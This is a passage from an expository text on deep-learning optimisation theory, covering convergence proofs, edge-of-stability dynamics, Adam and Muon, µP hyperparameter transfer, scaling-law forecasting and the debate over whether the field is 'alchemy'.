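With many weights, *g*² becomes the squared gradient norm, the sum of the squares of all the slopes, and curvature can differ between directions. The Hessian matrix contains the second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. *L* must be at least the sharpness all along the step, and the guaranteed fall is positive only if η is below 2/*L*.

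The loss 50*w*² has curvature 100 everywhere, so the threshold learning rate is 0.02. Its slope is 100*w*, so each step with learning rate η multiplies *w* by 1 − 100η. At a learning rate of 0.019, the factor is −0.9. Each step takes the weight across the minimum but lands it 10% closer, and after 50 steps its distance from the minimum is about 0.5% of the starting distance. At 0.021, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance is about 117 times the starting distance.

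The lemma also implies that the gradient becomes small. The usual losses cannot go below zero, so the total decrease cannot exceed the starting loss. With *L* = 100 and η = 0.01, each step lowers the loss by at least 0.005 times the squared gradient norm. If the loss starts at 2, at least one squared gradient norm must be 0.01 or less within 40,000 steps, because otherwise the loss would fall by more than 2. If the run continues indefinitely, the gradient tends to zero.

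Sun (2019) points out in *Optimization for deep learning* that neural networks do not satisfy the assumption of this textbook convergence theorem, because no single *L* bounds the curvature for all weights. For example, a network with two weights that predicts *v* × *w* × input, trained on one example with input 1 and answer 1, has the loss (*vw* − 1)². Its curvature in the *w* direction is 2*v*², which has no upper limit. If the weights stay within a bounded region, an *L* exists for that region, but Sun warns that it can be exponentially large, and the permitted learning rate would then be too small to be useful.

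Even where the theorem applies, a small gradient does not guarantee a low loss. At *v* = *w* = 0, the two-weight network has a loss of 1 and a gradient of zero, although any pair of weights whose product is 1 would give a loss of zero. The point is a saddle, because raising both weights together lowers the loss and moving them in opposite directions raises it. The gradient is also zero at a poor local minimum and nearly zero on a high plateau.

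### Saddle points and the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

Gradient descent usually moves away from a saddle. Near the one above, with a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the average of *v* and *w* by about 1.02, so a run that starts one millionth away escapes in about 700 steps. The exception is a run that starts with *v* exactly equal to −*w*, which converges to the saddle.

In 2016, Lee, Simchowitz, Jordan and Recht proved that gradient descent from a random start, with a learning rate below 1/*L*, has zero probability of converging to a saddle that has a direction of negative curvature. The theorem doesn't limit how long gradient descent takes to leave a saddle. A year later, Du and colleagues constructed functions with a series of saddles, each of which takes several times as long to leave as the one before, so the total time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.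 Jin and colleagues proved that with occasional small random pushes, the number of steps depends only weakly on the number of dimensions. The noise from training on small random batches may have a similar effect, but the proof covers only pushes that are equally likely in every direction.

Adding a layer to the example violates the assumption about curvature. When all its weights are zero, the loss (*uvw* − 1)² also equals 1 and has a zero gradient, but every second derivative is zero as well. No direction has negative curvature, so the 2016 theorem does not cover this point. Even a method that avoids every saddle may end in a poor local minimum.

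The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition rules out both kinds of trap by assumption. It requires the squared gradient norm to be at least 2μ times the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible one, for some positive number μ. The gap is therefore zero wherever the gradient is zero. With η = 1/*L*, the descent lemma guarantees that each step lowers the loss by at least the squared gradient norm divided by 2*L*, which is at least a fraction μ/*L* of the gap. If μ = 1 and *L* = 100, the gap shrinks by at least 1% per step and falls to a hundredth of its initial size within about 460 steps.

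That would be close to a proof of claim 2, but someone would still have to show that a given network satisfies the condition. The two-weight network violates it at zero, where the gradient vanishes and the gap is 1. So a proof can at best show that the condition holds along the path training takes.

### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

Theorists have shown this for extremely wide networks. Their main tool is the neural tangent kernel, a table with one row and one column for each training example. Each entry is the dot product of the gradients of the network's predictions on two examples, taken with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step that corrects one prediction changes the other.

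Let *r* be the list of errors on the training examples, *K* the kernel, and the loss half the sum of the squared errors. When the training steps are very small, the errors change at the rate −*Kr*. The squared gradient norm is at least 2λ times the loss, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of *K*. This is the PL condition with μ = λ, so the loss falls to zero exponentially fast as long as λ stays positive.

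In an ordinary network, *K* changes as the weights move, and λ could fall to zero. Making the network wide enough prevents this. In the standard set-up, each of *m* hidden units contributes to the output with a factor of about 1/√*m*. If all the units shift together, each weight needs to move only about 1/√*m* to change the output by a useful amount. With 10,000 units, that is about a hundredth. Since *K* is a sum over all the units and none of them has moved far, *K* stays close to its starting value.

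The proofs require very wide networks. In 2018, Du, Zhai, Póczos and Singh proved convergence for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs when the number of hidden units grows as the sixth power of the number of examples. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has 50,000 training images, and the sixth power of 50,000 is about 10²⁸. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi later proved convergence for similar networks when the number of weights is on the order of the square of the number of examples. For CIFAR-10 that is 2.5 billion weights, which a computer can store but is far more than people use for such a task.

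The argument fails for large language models. They have hundreds of billions of weights but train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and must predict each one. When there are more predictions than weights, *K* must have an eigenvalue of zero, so λ = 0 and the proof gives no guarantee.

Wide networks in this regime also learn differently from networks in practice. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the responses of their hidden units barely change during training. The network combines the random features it started with and develops no new ones, which researchers call lazy training. Because the features barely adapt to the data, theories of lazy networks often predict that learning a task takes more examples than a real network needs.

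The survey also reproduces an experiment in which the same small network trains in either way, depending on the scale of its output. The network had 200 hidden units and was trained to match a target network with three. When its output was multiplied by 30, the loss fell while the weights hardly moved. The weights grew and gathered around the target network's three directions when the output was multiplied by 0.1 instead. Dividing the output by the width rather than its square root can produce this second behaviour in infinitely wide networks too, but the simple argument from a fixed *K* then no longer applies. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) likewise says that these theorems may explain convergence at large width without explaining how features form.

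Lazy theory may still describe some real training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it approximately describes fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model on a narrower task.

### Sharpness at the edge of stability

One can test the descent lemma's condition on a real network by measuring the sharpness during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) did this for many networks in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They used all the training examples in every step to avoid noise from random batches.

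One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a tiny learning rate, the sharpness rose almost throughout training, a tendency they named progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, it rose to the threshold of 2/0.01 = 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, further each time, as in the quadratic example. After about 215 steps, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. The loss then resumed its fall, with frequent small rises, whereas on a quadratic the run would have diverged. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200 for the rest of the run.

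The researchers called this regime the edge of stability. They found it in fully connected and convolutional networks with several kinds of unit, and in a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained on Wikipedia text. In one experiment, they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped once training was back at the edge, so the higher learning rate had been limiting it.

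At the edge of stability, *L* is at least 2/η, so the decrease in loss that the descent lemma guarantees is zero or negative. The lemma is still true, but it cannot show that the loss will fall. Proofs that the loss falls at every step cannot describe these runs either, because the loss sometimes rises.

An engineer could restore the guarantee by using a smaller learning rate, but training would take many more steps. Cohen and colleagues followed the path that infinitely small steps would take for VGG, a standard image network. The sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so a learning rate that satisfied the lemma throughout would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps, about 50 times faster. The researchers also tried the traditional recommendation of resetting the learning rate at each step to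 one divided by the current sharpness, which guarantees that the loss falls each time. This did clearly worse than a fixed learning rate that often made the loss go up.

In ordinary training with small random batches, however, the sharpness doesn't settle at a value predictable from the learning rate, although larger learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, sharpness tends to drop near the end of training. Progressive sharpening is also weaker on easy tasks and in shallow or very wide networks, so the lemma's condition is easiest to meet in the settings that proofs already cover.

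### Why the swings do not grow without limit

A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so swings that start growing keep growing. In a neural network the curvature varies, and Damian and colleagues showed in *Self-Stabilization* (2022) that large swings move the weights towards places where the curvature is lower.

A two-weight example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, makes the mechanism visible. Leaving out two small terms, the loss is

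½*yx*² − ε*y*,

where ε is a small positive number. The loss surface is a valley, with *x* measuring the distance from its floor and *y* the position along it. The curvature across the valley equals *y*, so the valley gets narrower as *y* increases. The term −ε*y* tilts the floor so that gradient descent moves towards larger *y*, which produces progressive sharpening.

With a learning rate of 0.3, the threshold is 2/0.3, or about 6.67. Once *y* passes it, *x* flips sign at each step and grows. But the slope in the *y* direction is ½*x*² − ε, which becomes positive when *x*² exceeds 2ε, and gradient descent then moves *y* back down. For ε = 0.01, that happens when *x* is more than about 0.14 from the floor. Once *y* falls below 6.67, the swings in *x* shrink, *y* starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats.

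The same calculation works for a general loss. If the weights sit a distance *x* from their average position along the sharpest direction, the gradient there contains an extra term, ½*x*² times the gradient of the sharpness. Every step taken during a swing therefore also moves the weights slightly towards lower sharpness, and the effect grows with the square of the swing's size. Traditional analyses omit this term because it comes from the third derivatives of the loss, and they stop at the second.

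The feedback isn't guaranteed to work in every problem, and Berthier notes that artificial examples exist in which the sharpness does not stay below the threshold. In the simplified formula above, if *x* is exactly zero, no swing starts and *y* rises forever, but one of Berthier's two omitted terms keeps *x* slightly away from zero.

### Central flows

The swings are erratic, and when there are several sharp directions, the swings along them affect one another and can become chaotic. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) therefore predict the smoothed path instead of each step.

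Averaging the gradient over many swings cancels the back-and-forth part and leaves the gradient at the average position, plus half the average of *x*² times the gradient of the sharpness. The average of *x*² is unknown, but in the experiments the sharpness stops at 2/η, so the researchers solve for the one value at which the swings' downward push on sharpness cancels progressive sharpening. In Berthier's example this value is 2ε, because the slope ½*x*² − ε then averages zero. The resulting smooth path, called the central flow, follows the gradient downhill but removes whatever part of the motion would raise the sharpness above 2/η. When several directions reach the threshold, a matrix of average swings replaces the single number, and a solvable optimisation problem determines it.

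The central flow makes numerical predictions that a real run can contradict. In one test, a small image transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at about step 2,900, and a second direction reached it at about step 3,600. The real weights stayed close to the central flow throughout, while the path of infinitely small steps moved further and further away. The flow also predicted the smoothed training loss and the average size of the swings along three separate directions. This agreement is unlikely to be an accident, because the calculation starts from the same initial weights and does not refit anything to the run.

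The central flow also explains how a run can make progress while its loss keeps going up and down. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss never rises along the flow. The loss at the real weights is higher because those weights are on the valley's walls instead of its floor, and this loss changes with the size of the swings. But the proof does not guarantee a minimum rate of progress, so the flow could in principle stop at a high loss.

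The researchers acknowledge that they derived the flow by informal reasoning and that it becomes less accurate at very large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. Errors are also more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. The account so far covers only training on all the examples at once, and it assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it.

Later work has clarified the derivation but has not turned it into a general theorem. Berthier obtains the central flow as the limit of gradient descent in an ever steeper valley, but he describes his results as strongly supported conjectures and has to assume that the sharpness stays below the threshold. In *Edge Flow* (2026), Marion compared several models with a training run of a convolutional network on 1,000 images. When the run first reached the edge of stability, the sharpness overshot the threshold and oscillated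 around it. The central flow does not capture this because it imposes the threshold instantly. Rigorous proofs exist for much simpler cases. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent on one specially constructed function ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

### Adam and its convergence proofs

For years the standard method for training language models has been Adam, and engineers seldom use plain gradient descent. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its slope and one of its squared slope. It moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second, so a weight whose slopes are always small moves about as far as one whose slopes are large.

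In 2018, Reddi, Kale and Kumar found an error in Adam's original convergence proof and constructed a simple problem in which Adam moves a weight in the wrong direction. The weight must stay between −1 and 1, and the slopes it receives repeat in a cycle of three, which in the version below are 3, −1 and −1. The average slope is positive, so the best value is −1. Adam runs without momentum, using the latest slope in place of a running average of slopes, and its average of squared slopes keeps a tenth of its old value at each step.

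| Slope | Adam divides by | Adam moves the weight by | Gradient descent moves it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05η | −3η |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76η | +η |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97η | +η |
| Whole cycle | | +0.68η | −η |

The large slope increases the number Adam divides it by, so its size has almost no effect on the step. The two small slopes together move the weight further in the opposite direction, and it ends at 1, the worst possible value.

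With the long averages that people normally use, the divisor would hardly change within a cycle and Adam would move in the right direction. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings in the usual range, Adam fails on some other problem. They also proposed a modified version whose divisor can never decrease. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that Reddi and colleagues had chosen the settings first and the problem afterwards. If the problem is fixed first and the user then makes the average of squared slopes long enough, unmodified Adam converges, though in some cases only to the neighbourhood of a point with zero gradient.

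Other convergence proofs for Adam, including a short one from 2020 by Défossez and colleagues, typically assume a bound on the curvature, as the descent lemma does. Most show only that the gradient becomes small. The curvature assumption has the same problem as before, because Adam also trains at an edge of stability. For Adam, the relevant sharpness is measured after rescaling each weight by its own divisor, and with the usual momentum setting of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η instead of 2/η.

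Cohen and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends central flows to Adam itself and to AdamW, a common variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In the paper's tests on representative networks, the new flows followed the real weights more closely than a flow that ignores the swings.

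### Why Adam and Muon do better on language models

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all directions, and the sharpest direction limits how large it can be. Suppose a loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. At a learning rate of 0.019, the error in the sharp direction falls tenfold in 22 steps, while the error in the flat direction takes about 12,000. With a separate learning rate of 190 for the flat direction, both would take 22 steps.

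Adam's divisors come from slopes, not curvature, so it isn't obvious that they should supply these separate rates. The analysis of RMSProp gives a reason. At the edge of stability, the swings add to the squared slopes, which enlarges the divisors and shortens the steps until training is just stable. The swings also move the weights towards flatter regions, where the divisors shrink and the steps lengthen again. Cohen and colleagues call this second effect acceleration through regularisation.

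The gap between steep and flat directions is especially wide in language because most words are rare. A word that makes up one millionth of the text contributes about one millionth of the average loss, so directions that matter only for that word are correspondingly flat. Kunstner and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explains much of Adam's advantage. In their experiments, gradient descent learned rare words slowly, while Adam learned rare and common words at similar speeds. They reproduced the effect in other kinds of network, and even in a linear model, by using data with similarly unequal category frequencies.

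Unequal word frequencies don't fully explain Adam's advantage over gradient descent with momentum. In 2025, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto found that gradient descent with momentum can nearly match Adam on small language models if the batches are small and the tuning is careful. Word frequencies are just as unequal with small batches as with large ones, so the explanation must also involve batch size.

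Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights between two layers as a matrix rather than a list of separate numbers. It replaces the running average of the gradient with the nearest matrix whose singular values, meaning its strengths in different directions, are all about 1. For example, an averaged gradient with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) has strength 1.9 in the direction where both inputs rise together and only 0.1 in the direction where one rises and the other falls. If the gradient has been steady, Adam divides each entry by its own size and gets a matrix of ones, whose strengths are 2 and 0, so the weak direction is lost. Muon gets the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), with strength 1 in both directions.

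Wang and colleagues (2025) connect this to rare words and facts. If a layer stores associations as separate directions in its weight matrix, the common ones dominate the gradient, and evening out their strengths lets the rare ones grow too. Their experiments and their analysis of a simplified memory model support this explanation, although a real language model has many layers that interact. Other researchers have proved that Muon makes the gradient small under assumptions like those of the descent lemma, but these proofs don't explain why it should beat Adam. Research on Muon's stability is only beginning. Regis and Chewi cite 2026 work in which Islamov and colleagues find an edge of stability in non-Euclidean gradient descent, a family of methods that includes an idealised Muon without momentum.

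### What remains unproved about reaching a low loss

Anyone with the training examples can check claim 2 for a finished run by computing the loss, without a theorem. Theory matters for predicting whether a planned run will succeed.

The proofs cover learning rates small enough for the descent lemma, saddles with a direction of negative curvature, and networks so wide that their features barely change. No published proof shows that a network of ordinary width, trained at an ordinary learning rate on real data, will reach a low loss. Experiments fill part of the gap. The threshold of 2/η and the central flow are well tested for training on all the examples at once, so someone who starts a run in that setting can expect them to hold. They describe how training proceeds but don't establish how low the loss will get.

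Three facts do not yet have an explanation that applies to realistic networks. Sharpness rises during training, and the path often ends at a low loss instead of a poor stationary point. Also, before the edge of stability, gradient descent often stays very close to the path it would follow with infinitely small steps, although the best general bounds allow the two paths to separate exponentially fast. Cohen and colleagues note that these bounds are far too pessimistic.

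An engineer planning a large run therefore cannot calculate a suitable learning rate from these theorems. Engineers usually try several rates on smaller networks and carry the best one over to the large network, which requires assumptions of its own.

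## Choosing a training recipe by experiment

Engineers experiment to choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training, such as the learning rate, the number and width of the layers, the batch size and the size of the starting weights. A training recipe is a full set of hyperparameters together with the code and data. Engineers first test a recipe with checks that take seconds, and finish by forecasting the result of a training run that may be too expensive to repeat.

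### Checking the code on small cases

The chain rule proves that backpropagation is correct, but a program may still implement it wrongly. A finite-difference check compares the program's slope with one measured directly. The one-weight loss (2*w* − 6)² has a slope of −16 at *w* = 1. The loss is 16.016004 at *w* = 0.999 and 15.984004 at *w* = 1.001, a change of −0.032 over a distance of 0.002, which also gives −16. If the programmer had forgotten to multiply by the input, 2, the program would report −8, and this disagreement would be much larger than rounding causes and would remain even if the distance were shrunk.

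Checking a weight's slope numerically takes two extra evaluations of the loss, so engineers check only a sample of the weights or use a smaller copy of the network. Agreement between the numerical estimate and the program's slope shows that the program correctly differentiates the loss as coded. That loss may still be the wrong one, or the program may misuse a correct slope when it updates the weights.

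The second fault has fooled experts. In a 2017 talk, the machine learning researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht gave three examples of unstable training. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they report that one of these was a software bug. Adam keeps an average of squared slopes, which retains a set fraction of its old value at each step. A change in rounding had raised that fraction from 0.999 to 1, so the average ignored every new slope and the program ended up dividing by zero.

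Trying to fit a handful of examples would probably catch such a bug, though a gradient check would not. The engineer picks perhaps ten training examples and trains on them until the loss is almost zero. A network with thousands of weights should manage this unless two identical inputs have different labels. If the loss stalls, the cause may be a layer that receives no gradient or a badly wrong learning rate. Success is only weak evidence that the data are correct, because the network would memorise ten wrong labels just as easily if a loading error had given every photograph another photograph's label.

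### Random seeds and ablations

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Suppose three runs of recipe A, with different seeds, end at losses of 2.01, 2.04 and 2.07, and three runs of recipe B end at 1.99, 2.03 and 2.06. B's average loss is 0.013 lower. With only one run of each, B could have looked better by 0.08 or worse by 0.05, so these results don't establish that B is better.

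The search for hyperparameters also involves luck. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a paper on tuning large networks, reports the results of repeating a search 25 times on a German-to-English translation task. When each search tried only five settings on the full-size network, a quarter of the searches scored 33.62 or less on a standard measure of translation quality, while the best scored 35.45. A researcher who ran one search for a new method and one for an old method could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the method.

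Consistent results across seeds rule out only a lucky choice of seed. The runs share code and data, so a mistake in either affects all of them.

An ablation removes one component of a recipe and trains again, to find out whether the component helps. If the loss doesn't get worse, the component may be useless. But two components can each prevent the same problem, so that removing either one has no effect while removing both makes training diverge. Testing all combinations would reveal this, but it takes 16 runs for four components and about a million for twenty. For a fair comparison, the engineer also has to retune the learning rate after each removal, because the old rate suited the full recipe. Even a careful ablation only shows that a component helps in the tested setting. It doesn't explain why, so it gives little reason to expect the same benefit in a much larger network.

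### The maximal update parameterisation

Running hundreds of trials on a very large network would cost too much, but copying the settings of a small one often fails. In *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate for a simple image network changed by roughly a factor of ten as the width (the number of units per layer) rose from 256 to 8,192. At the small network's best rate, the large one performed very badly or diverged.

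The reason is that a hidden unit adds up one product for each of the *n* units before it. The weights start out random, so the products partly cancel and their sum grows only like √*n*. A training step moves all the weights in a coordinated way, so their effects add up. Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, so a step changes the sum by up to *n* times that rate. In a network 16 times wider, the same learning rate can change the unit's output 16 times as much.

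Dividing every learning rate by 16 would make the embedding (the table that stores a list of numbers for each token) learn 16 times too slowly, because looking up a token involves no sum over *n*. Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterisation, or µP, gives each type of layer its own rule. With Adam, the changes for a network 16 times wider are as follows.

| Part of the network | Learning rate | Variance of the random starting weights |
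|---|---|---|
| Embedding | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |
| Output layer | divided by 16 | divided by 256 |

Yang and Hu chose these rules so that every layer keeps learning features as the width goes to infinity, unlike the layers of the lazy networks in the convergence proofs. If the curve of final loss against learning rate settles into a fixed shape as the width grows, its lowest point settles too. An engineer can then find the best rate on a narrow network and use the rules to set the rate for a wider one.

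In *Tensor Programs V*, settings tuned on a network with 13 million weights gave BERT-large, a language model with 350 million, a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. Copying the tuned settings without µP made training diverge. Settings tuned on a 40-million-weight network gave a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3 a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with the original settings. That tuning used 7% as much compute as the main training run.

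The researchers admit that the GPT-3 comparison did not isolate the effect of µP. The rerun mistakenly used a different method of encoding word positions. The researchers also switched the µP run to 32-bit arithmetic to stop it from diverging, while the rerun used 16-bit. Either difference could account for part of the gap. Some settings also fail to transfer. Those that limit overfitting depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the network, and the best size for the starting weights did not carry over well to deeper networks.

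### Why transfer works at ordinary widths

µP's derivation assumes that the width grows without limit while the number of training steps and the dataset stay fixed. It also assumes that weight updates line up closely with a layer's inputs, which is why their effects add up. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this alignment in language models and found that the assumption held only briefly at the start of training. Their batches contained about a million tokens, while their layers had at most 6,144 inputs. An update that combines so many tokens lines up only weakly with any one of them, so wide layers soon stop needing the smaller steps that µP prescribes.

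Weight decay, the slight shrinking of the weights in AdamW, compensates. The shrinkage at each step is usually the learning rate times a decay setting, and after a while the size of a step relative to the weights depends on the square root of that product. If µP divides the learning rate by 16 and leaves the decay setting alone, relative steps become four times smaller in the wide network. If the engineer also multiplies the decay setting by 16, relative steps become the same size at both widths. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well only when the decay setting was increased this way, which cancels µP's scaling for most of the run. µP's remaining effect is a gentler start, and in some experiments they got good transfer without µP by raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning.

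Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, started from a recipe in which every layer's learning rate already shrinks with width. µP differs from this recipe in four ways, and they tested all 16 combinations of those differences. Adding only µP's larger embedding learning rate nearly matched full µP, and removing that larger rate from µP made training unstable again.

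These experiments support transferring learning rates in the settings people have tested, but they weaken the original explanation of why it works. *Tensor Programs V* also describes an unsolved puzzle. The small network must be wide enough that its best learning rate has stopped changing with width, but its loss must still be far from its limit, or training the large network would be pointless. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) shows in artificial examples that an infinite-width limit can exist without producing the savings seen in practice. Engineers therefore have no theorem for predicting when the rules will fail on a new design. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) still describes reliable transfer as an open problem for large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks.

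### Scaling laws and the problem of the floor

Hyperparameter transfer suggests how to train the large network, and a scaling law forecasts the loss it will reach. The usual formula is

*L*(*C*) = *F* + *A* × *C*^(−α),

where *C* is the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *F* is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Language has a floor because even a perfect predictor could not always guess the next word. *A* and α are positive numbers fitted to small runs.

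Suppose the loss above its floor falls from 0.80 to 0.64 when compute rises tenfold. That is a factor of 0.8, which corresponds to an α of about 0.097. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks this loss by the same factor, so another one should bring it to 0.64 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

Nobody observes the floor directly. A curve with a floor of 1.70 exactly fits the two measured losses, 2.50 and 2.34, but so does a curve with any other floor below 2.34, and each floor gives a different forecast.

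| Assumed floor | Forecast at 10 times more compute | At 100 times more | At 10,000 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.19 | 2.05 | 1.80 |
| 1.70 | 2.21 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.19 | 2.13 |

A third run helps to locate the floor only if its loss is very precise. If the third loss is 2.212, the three points give a floor of 1.70, but if an unlucky seed raises that loss to 2.222, they give 1.89.

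Real forecasts have failed because of a wrong floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports that a power law with no floor, fitted to small language models from the Pythia family, predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the family's 12-billion-weight model. Adding a floor cut the forecast error on LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, from 22% to 6%. On a second version of the family, trained on text with duplicates removed, the error fell only from 22% to 10%.

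Poor tuning can hide a scaling law. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to networks with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million. They saw no law when they tried four random hyperparameter settings at each size. With 64 settings a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately. Small networks need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

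Even with careful tuning, the forecasts of Lourie and colleagues became unreliable further from the data. Separate fits, each based on 128 runs, gave similar forecasts near the data but diverged beyond it because their estimated floors varied widely. This affected the choice of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the signals at a steady scale and can go before or after each main operation. With a separate floor fitted for each design, the "after" design was forecast to overtake the "before" design at sizes nobody had tested, but with a shared floor "before" stayed ahead. The researchers sensibly preferred "before", because it did better within the measured range and was easier to tune.

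Some long extrapolations succeed. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a law to networks that analyse particle collisions, using the best of several learning rates and seeds for each of 136 combinations of compute and network size. They then trained five more networks with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit, and the largest forecast error was 0.66%. This is a demanding test because the forecasts in the table above differ by about 3% or more at 100 times the compute.

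A good practice is to leave out the largest of the small runs, fit the law to the rest and see whether it predicts the ones left out. If its errors grow steadily with size, the exponent or the floor is probably wrong. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends this and warns that a change in the data or the training method can change the curve. Passing the test supports a forecast for the next size up with the same recipe but does not guarantee that the trend will continue.

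A mistaken scaling law can waste a lot of compute. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, as compute grows, the number of weights should rise much faster than the amount of data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should rise at the same rate. By then, developers had already trained several large language models on too little data.

### Forecasting performance on tasks

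Loss is an average over many predictions, so a model with a lower loss can still do worse on the particular tasks users usually care about. In the GPT-3 experiment, the µP model had a lower loss than the rerun but scored lower on one version of LAMBADA (74.7% versus 77.1%).

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after suitable rescaling, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some tasks stop improving, or even get worse, as networks grow. It proposes training a second network to make the forecasts, so the user has to trust another trained network. These forecasts beat a standard formula by 44% on average across 66 tasks.

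*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) provides more favourable evidence. Its forecasts had an average error below 3 percentage points for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the fitted runs. The fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above random guessing, so it is little help in predicting when a model will first become able to do a task, which people assessing dangerous abilities often want to know.

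An engineer who is only comparing two recipes on the same data can choose the one with the lower loss, although nobody can say in advance which tasks the model will handle. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites 2025 work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have similar abilities whenever their losses are equal, even if their designs differ. This reasoning fails when the recipes use different data.

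### Is this alchemy?

Researchers have argued publicly over whether such experiments are enough. In a 2017 talk accepting an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Rahimi and Recht compared the field to alchemy. They later explained that they meant a way of working that produces practical results without much understanding, and wrote that "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort.

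Their main remedy was better experiments. They wanted researchers to work like experimental physicists, running simple, controlled experiments that isolate one effect, and to prove simple theorems where possible. They objected to experiments whose only goal is to beat a benchmark score.

They also argued that gradient descent succeeds partly because engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, and discard the designs that fail. A faster optimiser may do worse on the surviving designs because engineers chose them to suit gradient descent. If they are right, gradient descent's good record applies to networks already adapted to it, and may not hold for a new design.

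In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the charge of alchemy insulting and wrong. He replied that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite good results, when their training had no convergence guarantee. He compared using only methods that have a theory to looking for lost keys under a street light because it is bright there.

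LeCun's history is a good reason to use methods that nobody fully understands, but a user can't judge from it how far to trust a particular method. It also doesn't address what Rahimi and Recht asked for, which was more effort in justification, "not less invention". The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a middle position in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*. He agreed with LeCun about practice, but added that someone who wants to understand these methods may be wise to start where the light is good and work outwards.

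### The case for a learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that the missing theory is starting to appear. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with physics. Just as a gas law predicts pressure without tracking each molecule, learning mechanics aims to predict averages such as the loss without tracking each weight. Their evidence includes scaling laws, µP and the edge of stability. They favour accurate predictions about typical runs over worst-case bounds, so even a complete theory of this kind need not guarantee a network's answer to any particular input.

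Simon and colleagues reply to the objection that decades of work have failed to produce a theory by saying that large networks are recent, that researchers can now test ideas on them quickly, and that other sciences also took decades. They answer the complaint that theorists understand only toy networks by saying that partial theories already help engineers, for example in scaling hyperparameters. The findings about weight decay complicate that example. µP's rules are useful, but one of the main assumptions behind them fails early in training.

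Other critics say that a model's high-level behaviour, such as its abilities and goals, is what matters. Simon and colleagues accept that this needs separate study, which they compare to psychology, and they compare learning mechanics to physics. They also agree with critics who want a theory of data, because a network's behaviour depends on the structure of its training data. Some people expect AI systems to work out the theory before humans do. Simon and colleagues reply that human experts will probably stay involved, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand.

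Simon and colleagues write that "the training and application of large models remains more alchemy than science". One test they set for a future theory is to calculate a scaling law's exponent from the data, the network and the optimiser before anyone trains a model. No existing theory can do this reliably in realistic settings, so engineers must still fit the exponent to small runs.

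## Estimating accuracy on new data

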